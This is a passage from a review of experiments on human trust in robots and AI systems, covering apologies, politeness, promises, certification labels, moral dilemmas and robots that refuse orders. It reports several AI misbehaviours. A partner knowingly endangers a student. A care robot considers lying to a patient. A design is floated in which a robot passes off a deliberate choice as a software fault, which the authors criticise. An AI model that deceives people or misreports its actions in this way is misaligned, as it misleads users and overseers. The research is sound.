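| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the explosion, but before the partner explained it, the ratings were nearly identical in the two missions. Ability ratings had fallen furthest, so students seem to have assumed at first that their partner had missed the explosive. When the partner then blamed its sensor, its benevolence and integrity scores returned almost to their starting levels. When it instead said it had taken the risk on purpose, its benevolence score fell further and its integrity score barely moved. The partner had put the mission ahead of the student's safety, but it had not been selfish or broken an explicit promise.

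Human and robot partners did not differ significantly. But with only 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Both partners were characters on a screen, so the robot was not physically present and the human was in no real danger.

Part of the gap between the explanations may be due to their wording. The partner that blamed its sensor also said it had failed to advise the student correctly, and Kox and colleagues acknowledge that this may have worked as an apology. The partner that chose the fast route admitted exposing the student to danger but did not say it had been wrong. A fairer comparison would have both partners admit fault, or neither. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

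Robot makers could misuse this result. If people forgive errors more readily than choices, a company has a reason to make its robot describe an unwelcome choice as an error. For example, the woman's robot might have phoned her daughter because its rules required it, then blamed a software fault. She would probably think better of the robot than if it had told her the truth, but she would expect the next update to stop the calls. Kox and colleagues argue that an honest explanation can help people understand a partner's real priorities. If the aim is calibrated trust, the fall in perceived benevolence after the honest account of a choice may have been a success.

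### Repeated mistakes and better apologies

A robot's apologies may become less convincing if it keeps apologising for the same thing. In an online warehouse game, 400 Americans worked with a robot that fetched ten boxes. In four of the five groups, it brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each mistake, depending on the group, it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better, or said nothing. In the fifth group, it made no mistakes.

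Before the game, participants rated how much they thought the robot could feel emotions and form intentions. These beliefs affected how well apologies and denials worked. Someone who thinks a robot cannot feel regret may hear "I'm sorry" as just a recorded message. This could help explain why the same apology repairs trust in one experiment but not in another. But bringing the wrong box is a performance failure, not a moral one, so the game does not show whether repeated apologies would work for a robot that kept breaking confidences.

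Kox and colleagues found signs that distrust carries over from one partner to the next. Whichever explanation came first, students trusted their partner less in the second mission than in the first, even though the researchers had stressed that this was a different partner. Someone whose first care robot revealed a secret might therefore trust its replacement less from the start.

Some researchers have tried to make the apology more persuasive. Okada, Kimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Two is better than one*, showed 168 people in Japan two short videos of a Pepper robot dropping a customer's ice cream. In both, the robot apologised, offered a replacement and waived the bill. In one, a second Pepper came over and apologised too. People were more forgiving when two robots apologised, and they rated the robot that had dropped the ice cream higher on both performance trust and moral trust.

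That robot behaved identically in both videos, so its behaviour can't justify the difference in its scores. The shop had only apologised more impressively. In a follow-up with 430 people, participants preferred a second robot that both apologised and cleaned up, which was at least of practical use. But dropping an ice cream is an accident, and a second robot's apology might not help much if the first robot had been caught lying.

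Jelínek and Fischer tried to repair trust after a moral violation. In the last section of their game, the robot that had turned on its teammate admitted its faults, expressed remorse, and then behaved well. Overall trust rose significantly. Because the apology and the good behaviour came together, the experiment cannot show which one worked. The good behaviour is the better reason to trust the robot again, since designers can easily program an apology.

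### The loss, the motive or the broken rule?

A robot that breaks a moral rule usually causes a loss, reveals a motive and violates an expectation at the same time, and the experiments differ in how far they separate the three. Losses clearly affect trust. In Kox and colleagues' missions, trust fell sharply after the explosion, before anyone had heard why it happened, so the drop did not depend on learning of a bad motive. It could reflect the danger itself or evidence that the partner had failed at its task.

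The evidence that apparent motives matter is stronger, because three experiments kept the loss constant. In one, players lost more trust in a robot that cost the team points for its own benefit. In another, more players took revenge on a robot that seemed to have frozen them on purpose. In the third, students thought less of a partner that had knowingly put them in danger. In each case, people could also use the motive to predict what the robot would do next, so the experiments don't show whether people were offended by the robot's conduct or were only revising their predictions.

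Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people apply this standard equally to humans and machines. Kox and colleagues cite research by Hidalgo and others, who concluded that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their results. They also cite an experiment in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of integrity or benevolence. In their own experiment, intentions mattered for both partners. The participants who judged Ray mostly treated the robot's answers like the woman's, but gave less weight to its responsibility. The results may conflict because the robots differed. People may look for intentions more in a partner that talks and explains its decisions than in a machine they only read about.

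Researchers also disagree about how to repair trust. Some have found, as in the accountant's interview, that denials work better after failures of integrity and apologies work better after failures of ability. Others have found the opposite. Sebo and colleagues' results only partly support the first view. It probably matters how believable the denial is, since the people judging the accountant had no proof of her guilt, but Echo's opponents had just heard it celebrate.

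The effect of the broken rule itself is the hardest to isolate. Ray's bad answers did the participants no harm, but people who thought the answers were bad still trusted Ray less, perhaps because they took the answers as a sign of bad character. To test the rule alone, researchers would need a robot that breaks it for a kind reason and does no damage. For instance, the woman's robot might secretly phone her daughter because it is worried about the woman, and the daughter might not pick up. If the woman trusted the robot less after finding out, neither malice nor harm could explain the loss of trust.

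## Does a robot gain trust by keeping or declaring ethical rules?

Robots lose trust when they lie or cheat, but honest robots do not necessarily gain any. People may take honesty for granted, as bank customers do with a cashier, and notice it only when it is missing. To test whether an ethical rule raises trust, researchers have to compare a robot that follows the rule with one that lacks it, not with one that breaks it. They also have to separate the effect of keeping a rule from the effect of declaring it. The woman with the heart tablets might trust her robot more because it has asked her before every phone call for a month, or because she read in its leaflet that it would.

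### Table-setting robots with none, one or three rules

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of politeness. In *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2022) programmed two robots to lay a table according to three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options, and be friendly. One was an industrial arm, and the other was a small wheeled robot that carried the cutlery in from another room on a tray. Neither looked human, and both communicated through text on a screen.

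Each robot had three versions. With no rules, the arm started at once and laid the table for a dairy meal. With one rule, "don't impose", it asked whether to start, whether the person wanted plates for a meat meal, and whether the result was satisfactory. With all three rules, it also introduced itself, offered to start now or in a minute or two, and thanked the person at the end. The version without rules was abrupt but not rude, so the experiments compared robots that followed a rule with robots that lacked it.

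The 203 participants were divided among eight experiments, one for each combination of robot, age group and format. There were 123 younger adults, mostly in their twenties, and 80 older adults, whose average age ranged from 69 to 75 across the groups. In all, 92 people met a robot in person and 111 watched videos. Everyone saw all three versions of one robot and answered questions about trust after each.

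Kumar and colleagues analysed the answers with ordinal regression, which suits ranked responses such as "agree" and "strongly agree". In the results below, a *z* further from zero means stronger evidence of a difference. Because they made several comparisons, they counted a result as significant only if *p* was below about 0.017.

| Comparison | *z* (ignoring sign) | *p* | More trust in |
|---|---|---|---|
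| One rule or none | 4.76 | < 0.001 | One rule |
| Three rules or none | 5.78 | < 0.001 | Three rules |
| Three rules or one | 1.21 | 0.447 | No clear difference |
| Live or video | 2.82 | 0.005 | Live |
| Older or younger adults | 2.56 | 0.01 | Older adults |

A single rule was therefore enough to raise trust. The extra options and friendliness made people enjoy the interaction more but had no detectable further effect on trust. Averaged over the three versions, 86% of responses in the live experiments expressed trust in the robot, compared with 73% in the video experiments. Older adults expressed trust in 83% of their responses, and younger adults in 76%.

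Older people trusted the robots more than younger adults did, but fewer of them preferred the version with three rules (49% versus 76%), and more preferred the version with none (27% versus 10%). A company that makes care robots should not assume that its customers want a robot to ask them about everything.

### Why good manners are weak evidence about morals

The rule against imposing resembles respect for autonomy in one way, since a robot that asks before it acts leaves the decision to the person. But the polite robots were also more useful. The arm without rules laid out dairy plates whatever the person was planning to eat, while the polite versions let her choose and would exchange the plates if she was unhappy. People may have trusted those versions more because they did the job better. The questionnaire cannot show whether this was the reason, because its few general questions about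 trust did not separate performance trust from moral trust.

Courtesy also requires very little of a robot and its maker. A moral rule matters most when someone would gain by breaking it, such as when a company could sell a customer's medical records. A robot could politely ask the customer for permission to share the records, thank her for refusing, and share them anyway.

People may mistake a robot's politeness for ethical behavior. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants watched a robot gatekeeper deal with a person in pictures and animations, and rated the polite version as both fairer and friendlier. In another study, a robot reminded people to take medication while they were busy with something else. Wording that showed consideration for the interruption worked better than wording that was merely friendly. But politeness did not always help people do what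 they had set out to do. In a study of a robot exercise trainer, people disliked the rude version but worked harder for it.

A student thesis, *Can Robots Gain Appreciation by Mimicking Moral Values?* (Jongen, 2019), came closer to testing morality. A small humanoid robot described a situation to each participant and then decided either to help its own group or to betray it. The choice had no significant effect on trust, but only 18 people took part, nine for each version. An experiment of that size has a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, around 1.4 standard deviations, so the result is weak evidence either way. The experiment also had no neutral version, so even a clear difference could have arisen because betrayal lowered trust, not because loyalty raised it.

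### A robot gives its word

A promise is a small ethical rule that a robot declares for itself. In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) tested whether hearing a promise makes people more willing to risk money. In their experiment at the University of Pisa, 162 students each played one round of a trust game with a partner.

1. The student chose Out or In. Out ended the game and paid each player €5.
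2. If the student chose In, the partner decided whether to roll a die.
3. If the partner refused to roll, it won €14 and the student got nothing.
4. If the partner rolled, it won €10. The student won €12 unless the die showed a one, which paid nothing.

If the partner rolled, the student earned an average of €10 (5/6 × €12), so choosing In had a higher expected payoff than the safe €5 only if the partner was more likely than not to roll.

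The partner was a lifelike humanoid robot called FACE, a speaker box that lit up, or an actress. The actress, who had recorded the voice for both machines, wore the robot's wig and clothes and kept her face still. Before the student chose, the partner spoke one of eight messages. Four contained a promise, such as "Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word." The other four, such as "Good luck!", did not.

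The table shows how many students chose In. The counts are calculated from the published proportions.

| Partner | After a promise | After another message |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 21 of 25 (84%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Speaker box | 26 of 33 (79%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Actress | 15 of 22 (68%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

The promise made no significant difference with any of the partners. All three differences were in the expected direction, so promises may help a little, but the experiment was too small to tell. It would have had a good chance of detecting an effect with the robot only if the promise had raised the proportion choosing In from 76% to nearly 100%. A comparison with silence might also have shown a larger effect, because three of the four messages without a promise still encouraged the student to choose In, for instance by pointing out how much more money she could win.

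Cominelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the robot's promise increased trust among students who thought it very human-like. All 10 of these students who heard a promise chose In, as did 11 of the 13 who heard another message. The conclusion therefore depends on two refusals. If these had been distributed at random among the 23 students, both would have been in the group without a promise about 31% of the time. The evidence was stronger for the actress. Among students who rated her as very human-like, 12 of 14 chose In after a promise, compared with 8 of 15 without one. Students rated both the robot and the actress after the game, so the message may have affected how human their partner seemed.

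The robot's promise was also a poor guide to whether it would roll. Its software decided this according to an artificial "mood", which depended on how the student had behaved in front of it, or at random if the mood was neutral. Cominelli and colleagues do not mention the promise when they describe this procedure. Any student who trusted the robot more because of what it had said would have had a bad reason for doing so.

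### Labels that vouch for an AI system

Companies can also declare rules by using a certification label to tell customers that a product has met a published standard. Several experiments have tested labels on AI systems, though not on robots.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about a Swiss label with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same systems again, this time with the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

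These increases are hard to interpret because no control group gave two ratings without seeing a label. People who have just read about a certificate and are asked the same question again can easily guess what the researchers expect.

People may also trust a label without understanding it. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed another 12 people, and only two said that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected, while 11 said so of security. One interviewee dismissed the criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." The interviewees also wanted independent auditors with no financial ties to the company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) also found in interviews that credibility mattered, but interviewees disagreed on whether companies should certify themselves.

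de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used separate groups, which avoids the problem of repeated ratings. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to assess applicants. Some saw a label certifying it as trustworthy AI and others saw none. The second experiment added a more detailed label listing the seven requirements from the European expert group's guidelines. The third used the detailed label and included low-stakes systems that recommended music or television series.

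De Almeida and colleagues measured trust in the system's ability separately from trust in its benevolence and integrity, which is close to moral trust. The table shows how much higher trust was with a label than without one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment and label | Participants in experiment | Ability | Benevolence and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +0.84 |
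| Second, simple label | 232 | +2.06 | +1.53 |
| Second, detailed label | 232 | +2.63 | +1.97 |
| Third, detailed label (low stakes) | 846 | +0.77 | +0.99 |

In the third experiment, the effects were about the same when the stakes were high. The gains in the second experiment look too large to be reliable. In the first experiment, the same simple label on the same imaginary system raised trust in its ability by less than half as much. The first two experiments recruited people through social media and personal messages, while the third used a much larger sample designed to represent the British population, so its smaller figures are probably more reliable.

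The comparison between the two labels is the most relevant to ethical rules. Listing the principles raised trust in ability by a further 0.55 points and trust in benevolence and integrity by 0.41, so stating the rules seemed to increase trust beyond the effect of the seal of approval. But the detailed label was also longer, and participants read that experts had checked the system, so the gain might reflect an impression of thoroughness rather than approval of the principles.

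Seeing a certified system also made people trust an uncertified one less. In the third experiment, every unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not received a label, which may have made it look as if it had failed a test. Part of the apparent benefit of certification could therefore be distrust of uncertified systems.

One statement used to measure benevolence and integrity was "MyJob cares about my well-being." A certificate might lead an applicant to agree with this, even though it could not make a recruitment program care about her.

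### A certificate and a proof that changed little

Labels do not always raise trust. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let a financial adviser invest any part of it. Three groups had an AI adviser called FinBot. One group learned nothing about its quality, one read that the German testing organisation TÜV had certified it, and one read that a mathematical proof had shown it worked correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

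The proof was supposed to show that FinBot followed a rule to recommend a low-risk portfolio to any customer who did not want to take risks, whatever else the customer told it. In principle, such a proof is stronger than a certificate based on testing.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
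| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly among the three versions of FinBot. The higher median for the proven version could be due to chance, and nobody had real money at stake. People felt they understood the proven FinBot better than the one they knew nothing about. Later, participants read that their adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. This news affected their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had.

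Tausch and colleagues also report that a 2024 study by Wischnewski and others found no effect of AI certification labels. Wischnewski's group suggested that a label helps only when trust in a system is below a certain level. That could explain some of the disagreement with de Almeida and colleagues, if people are more suspicious of software that judges job applicants than of a bank's investment service.

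The wording may matter too. Tausch and colleagues included a warning in each description: the certificate did not guarantee that FinBot worked correctly, and the proof did not guarantee proper standards and processes. These warnings were honest, but they may have cancelled out the reassurance. Participants also answered questions about their finances and saw a proposed portfolio, so they could judge FinBot on more than a label. Similarly, after a week with her robot, the woman with the tablets would probably care less about a certificate on the box than about whether her reminders had come on time.

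### The missing experiment on declared rules

None of these experiments tested whether people trust a robot more when told which ethical rules it follows, or that it obeys a constitution, a code or a law. The label experiments come closest, but they used programs without bodies and don't separate the effect of the rules' content from that of the authority of whoever checked them. The Pisa robot did state a commitment, but only as an offer about one roll of a die, not as a standing rule about how to treat people.

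Some indirect evidence suggests that openness about rules helps a robot gain trust. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* (Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer, 2022) cites a study by Vitale and others in which users had a better experience with a system that openly communicated its privacy policies, and found it more dependable, among other things. Privacy policies are rules about how to treat people's information, but a better user experience is not the same as trust.

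A proper test would need at least four groups. In two groups, the robot would always ask before phoning a relative, and in the other two it would phone without asking. One group in each pair would be told beforehand that the robot always asks. Comparing the two groups whose robot asks would show how much the declaration adds to trust when the robot keeps to it. Comparing the two groups who were told nothing would show whether people trust a robot more for asking, even when they don't know it is following a rule. The group who were told about the rule and then saw the robot break it would show how much trust a false declaration loses.

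The groups that heard nothing about the rule should get other information of the same length, perhaps about the robot's battery. Otherwise, any increase in trust might come from learning more about the robot rather than from hearing about the rule. The researchers should also measure moral trust separately. The study should run for several weeks, because a declaration probably matters most before people have seen how the robot behaves.

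### Surveys about ethics and acceptance

Surveys can show whether people with fewer ethical worries are more willing to use robots. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues showed 341 people a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid robot that someone controlled from a tablet, talking to people at a Swiss business school. The respondents then rated statements about service robots from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

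Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues estimated how strongly each issue predicted the intention to use such a robot, holding the others constant. The coefficients below are standardised, so they can be read roughly like correlations.

| Issue | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Believing robots are safe and trustworthy | 0.380 |
| Wanting or expecting robots to act like humans | 0.325 |
| Seeing robots as a threat to privacy | −0.178 |
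| Holding someone responsible for what robots do | 0.079 |

The robot's autonomy and the loss of human jobs did not predict people's intentions, although job losses worried people most, with an average rating of 5.25. Together, the issues explained about half of the variation in intentions. This is weaker support for ethics than it seems, because the two best predictors were trust itself and a preference for human-like robots. Privacy and responsibility, which are closer to what most ethical rules cover, had much weaker relationships with intention.

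In the survey, people who saw robots as a greater threat to privacy also tended to consider them less safe and trustworthy, with a correlation of −0.44. This correlation reflects differences among respondents who had all watched the same robot. It doesn't show that a privacy rule would increase trust, because none of them had heard that the robot followed one.

Several explanations fit that correlation equally well. Worries about privacy may reduce trust, people who already distrust robots may suspect them of spying, or people who dislike new technology in general may rate robots poorly on everything. A privacy rule would raise trust only if the first explanation is right and people believe the robot will keep the rule. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the viewers that Pepper deletes what it records. Random assignment would make the two halves similar in their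 general attitudes, so a difference in trust would probably be due to the information.

A newer survey has the same limitation. *What Makes People Trust Robots?* (Nandi, 2026) describes a survey of 201 people in China about cooking robots, which identified four factors associated with trust: empathy, competence, reciprocity and assurance. Assurance concerns trust in institutions, so it might include confidence in the rules that govern robots. But people who trust their cooking robot may be more inclined to believe that it is properly regulated.

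### The evidence compared

| Study | What the researchers varied | Measure of trust | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Robot kept no, one or three politeness rules | Ratings | 203 younger and older adults | One or three rules beat none; no clear difference between one and three |
| Jongen | Robot was loyal or disloyal to its group | Ratings | 18 people | No significant effect |
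| Cominelli and colleagues | Partner gave a promise or another message | Choosing to risk money | 162 students, 50 of them with the humanoid robot | No significant overall effect; weak evidence of one among people who found the robot human-like |
| Scharowski and colleagues | AI before and after receiving a label | Ratings from 0 to 100 | 302 people in Switzerland | Up 9 points for high stakes and 7 for low; no control group |
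| de Almeida and colleagues | AI with no label, a simple label or one listing principles | Ratings of ability, and of benevolence and integrity | 128, 232 and 846 people | Labels raised both; listing principles raised them further |
| Tausch and colleagues | AI adviser with no information, a certificate or a proof | Ratings and imaginary investments | 520 people, including a group with a human adviser | No significant effect on either |
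| Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues | Nothing; everyone saw the same video | Ratings of safety and trust, and intention to use | 341 people | Privacy worries went with lower trust and intention |
| Cooking-robot survey described by Nandi | Nothing | Questionnaire | 201 people in China | Assurance and three other factors went with higher trust |

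## Which conduct do people trust when ethical rules conflict?

Ethical rules can each be reasonable yet impossible to follow together. Suppose the older woman's robot has three rules: prevent harm, deceive nobody, and do as she asks. She skips her heart tablet and tells the robot to keep quiet about it. Then her daughter rings and asks the robot whether she has taken it. Saying yes would deceive the daughter, and saying no would disobey the mother. Declining to answer would avoid both but do nothing about the missed dose, which may harm the mother. Software can detect such a conflict in advance, but somebody has to decide which rule takes priority, and that decision may affect how much people trust the robot.

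Philosophers have two standard answers. Deontology judges an action by whether it follows a set of rules or duties. A robot with a duty of honesty would not lie to the daughter, even to spare the family a row. Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences and favours whatever does the most good in total. A utilitarian robot would lie if it expected the lie to do more good than harm. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, apply the same distinction to ethical software. They class Winfield's consequence engine as utilitarian, because it scores what happens to each person, and programs that check a robot's plans against fixed norms as deontological. With either approach, the designer still has to rank the duties or score the outcomes.

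### One miner or four

Most experiments on this question use a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Utilitarians would divert it, while a strict duty not to kill seems to forbid doing so.

In a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, either a human repairman or a robot had to decide whether to divert a vehicle, sacrificing one person to save a larger group. According to Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, participants blamed the man more than the robot for diverting the vehicle, and the robot more than the man for leaving it alone. They still blamed both more for diverting it than for leaving it alone.

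Only part of this pattern has held up. In later studies, people consistently blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing, but often blamed the two about equally for diverting the vehicle. Researchers found the same results in Japan. Blame also depends on the robot's appearance. When Malle and others showed participants pictures of the agent in 2016, people blamed a human, a humanoid robot and an AI without a body more for acting than for doing nothing. Only a mechanical-looking robot received more blame for doing nothing.

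Wächter and Lindner had a humanoid robotic head tell the story aloud and found no significant difference between the two choices. Median blame was 30 for diverting the train and 50 for leaving it on its course, on a scale up to 100. But they had only 30 participants, and each heard only one ending, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Malle and colleagues presented the 2015 result as evidence that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. On Starr and colleagues' more careful reading, people gave similar answers for both when asked what the agent should do, which was to save the larger group, but they forgave a human more readily than a robot for failing to do it. Observers can imagine how hard it would be to kill an innocent man, so they partly excuse a repairman who cannot bring himself to do it, but they have less sympathy for the robot.

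All of these experiments measured blame for what an agent had already done, not trust in what it would do next. Someone might blame a robot for a death and still expect it to behave well in future, so the results are only a rough guide to trust.

### Robots that give moral advice

Starr and colleagues measured trust as well as blame. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes, and a repairman can divert it onto a side rail where one miner is working. He asks his assistant what to do. The assistant is either a human or a robot, and advises him either to divert the train or to let it continue.

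The robot could advise the repairman to divert the train, which is what people expect of a robot, or to leave it on its course, which would bring him less blame. The 555 people recruited online judged both robot and human advisers more favourably if they recommended diverting the train. The repairman could therefore be blamed more for following the advice that earned more trust.

Participants rated their trust in the adviser on the MDMT. Starr and colleagues call the scale's performance trust "capacity trust". Moral trust averaged 4.4 out of 7 for advisers who said to divert the train and 3.8 for those who said to leave it. It was also higher for humans (4.5) than for robots (3.7), and this gap seemed to be about the same whichever advice they gave. A robot could therefore gain moral trust by giving the advice people approved of, but people still trusted it less than a human who gave the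 same advice.

Performance trust followed a different pattern:

| Adviser | Advice | Blame (0–10) | Performance trust (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Divert the train | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Human | Leave it | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Robot | Divert the train | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Robot | Leave it | 5.3 | 3.9 |

The robot that recommended diverting the train was the only one people trusted more than its human counterpart on any of these measures. Its performance score differed by 1.3 points depending on its advice, although nothing in the story made it more skilled in either version. People seem to have taken its moral judgement as a sign of competence, much as viewers rated the robot Ray less reliable after hearing it give bad moral answers.

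The sample limits what can be concluded from these figures. Starr and colleagues excluded 39% of the people who read about a robot for saying that a robot was not a proper target of blame. They excluded others who did not think that giving advice deserved blame, or who split the blame between adviser and repairman. Just over half of the original participants remained. The results therefore describe people who are willing to hold a robot responsible, and who may also be more inclined to trust its morals.

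Starr and colleagues add that designers should not choose a robot's advice just because people trust it, since the most trusted advice may not be the most ethical.

### Why people may distrust a machine that adds up outcomes

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) suggests that a robot is unlikely to gain trust by making utilitarian choices, such as sacrificing one miner to save four. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people expect AI to make more utilitarian decisions but trust it less for making them. Digital Journal reports that people placed more trust in advisers, human or AI, who kept to moral rules, especially when the dilemma involved direct harm. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future.

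"Direct harm" may explain much of the conflict between the two results. The repairman in the mine only has to switch the track. In another version of the trolley problem, the only way to stop the vehicle is to push a man in front of it. Many people who would divert a train would refuse to push anyone, although the death toll is the same in both cases. An adviser that recommends pushing shows that it would use a person's body to stop a vehicle, and people might reasonably worry about what else it would do to them.

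The experiments also differed in other ways. Starr and colleagues asked about a robot assistant at the scene and excluded anyone who thought robots could not be blamed, whereas Myers and Everett asked about artificial advisers more generally. To test whether direct harm explains the difference, researchers could have the same robot advise on both diverting the train and pushing the man, and give everyone the same trust questionnaire.

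Myers and Everett's result is good news for people who want robots to follow ethical rules, because it suggests that a machine can gain trust by not deciding everything by adding up benefits and harms. But if people assume that machines are utilitarian, they may distrust even a robot that follows rules, so its maker would have to show them how it decides.

Tone may matter as well. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment that compared a warm chatbot with a competent-sounding one. In mild dilemmas, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In severe ones, they credited the competent chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it recommended accepting harm to one person to save several. People who dislike a utilitarian recommendation from a friendly machine might therefore accept it from a competent-sounding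 one. Tone would be a poor reason to trust the machine more, since the recommendation is the same.

### A lie for his own good

Care robots seldom have to choose who dies. Wächter and Lindner studied how people judge the smaller dilemmas these robots might face. They had a robotic head called Immanuel discuss four stories about its robot "colleagues" with 30 German-speaking students. A hidden experimenter controlled Immanuel.

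In the story closest to the woman with the tablets, a robot called Jonas looks after Mr Smith, who has a weak heart and will not exercise or eat properly. Jonas considers telling him, falsely, that the robot will be sent to the junkyard if Mr Smith does not improve. The lie would work. In another story, a robot minding a ten-year-old can let the child watch a film that the parent has forbidden. In a third, a cashier gives a shopping robot €10 too much, and the robot can return the money or give it to an orphanage. The fourth story is about the train in the mine.

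The table shows how much participants blamed the robot when it took the option that Wächter and Lindner class as utilitarian and when it took the other option. The last column shows how many participants wanted the utilitarian option before they heard what the robot had done.

| Utilitarian option | Blame for taking it | Blame for the alternative | Wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Mr Smith | 35 | 10 | 16 of 30 |
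| Allow the film | 80 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Give the cashier's money to the orphanage | 70 | 0 | 3 of 30 |
| Divert the train | 30 | 50 | 24 of 30 |

The differences over the film and the money were large and statistically significant. The lie also drew more blame than honesty, but that difference was no longer significant after Wächter and Lindner corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants divided almost equally over whether Jonas should lie. Those in favour mentioned the lie's usefulness nine times and called it a white lie six times. Those against said seven times that Mr Smith alone is responsible for his health, and five times that the lie would betray his trust in the robot. Some participants told Jonas to find another way to motivate Mr Smith, as a good carer probably would.

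Wächter and Lindner then added up the blame each kind of robot would receive across the four stories. A utilitarian robot would get 215 points, and a robot with familiar duties, such as honesty and not causing harm, would get 60. They conclude that rules or values would suit a companion robot better than utilitarian calculation.

The totals exaggerate the case against utilitarianism. Almost all of the difference comes from the film and the money, where a thoughtful utilitarian might well side with the participants. A parent who discovers that the robot ignores instructions may never leave a child with it again, and a utilitarian should take that into account. The robot that did best, with as few as 40 points, ranked values such as tradition and benevolence. But Wächter and Lindner derived its ranking from these same participants' ratings, so it was almost certain to please them.

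Participants judged the train dilemma differently from everyday situations. They counted lives when four miners were in danger, but talked about honesty, agreements and the people involved when a robot was shopping or minding a child. An engineer who designed a care robot around the trolley problem might therefore program it to weigh the wrong considerations.

### When a robot is asked to do wrong

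A robot that puts honesty or safety above obedience will sometimes have to refuse an order. Refusing could raise trust by showing that the robot has principles, or lower it by showing that the robot will not always do as it is told.

A robot can do damage before it reaches the point of refusing an order. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, point out that many robots are designed to clarify an ambiguous order before considering whether they should obey it. They showed 58 Americans videos of someone giving orders to a Pepper robot in a laboratory. In one version, the person told Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the right. In the other, Pepper asked the same question about inspecting a computer.

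After the first version, people were more inclined to believe that Pepper saw nothing wrong with knocking over a computer. They also became less sure themselves that it was wrong. Both effects were large, at about one standard deviation. No group heard the same request followed by a refusal, so the request itself may have caused some of the change. Jackson and Williams expect people to lose trust in a robot that seems willing to do wrong, but they did not measure trust in this study.

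In *Towards A Role Ethics Approach to Command Rejection*, Wen, Jackson and colleagues measured trust. They showed 128 Americans videos in which someone asked a robot instructor to help with cheating. The robot answered with a question, a refusal or a rebuke, and gave as its reason either a rule, such as "cheating is wrong", or its role, such as what a good instructor would do. The role-based reasons draw on Confucian ethics, which derives duties from a person's relationships with others.

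Trust in the robot increased whether it cited a rule or a role, and neither reason was clearly better. Both reasons also made people less likely to think that the robot should comply, whereas Pepper's practical question made them more likely to think so. Citing a rule made viewers somewhat more reflective than citing a role, although Wen and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

However, Wen and colleagues had no control group. They did not test a robot that helped the cheat or refused without giving a reason, so the rise in trust may be partly due to viewers spending longer with the robot. The viewers also watched the robot refuse to help someone else cheat, which is easy to admire, whereas the woman with the tablets would be refused herself.

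### Being on the receiving end

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 participants searched a burning building in a computer game with a robot teammate and needed its help with some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot did not come when called because it was helping someone evacuate, which players could not see. One group read only "I'm busy", while the other read that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. In both groups, the robot came back after 30 seconds.

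Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals during the game:

| Robot's reply | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Explanation | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation hardly reduced the loss of trust immediately after the refusal, but players who had received it regained nearly all their trust by the end. Ratings collected only straight after the refusal would have made explaining seem almost useless.

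The result was weaker on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, where trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without an explanation and by 5.8 with one. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size. The robot also refused because it had something more urgent to do, and players might react differently to one that refused because the order was wrong.

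### The disobedience benchmark

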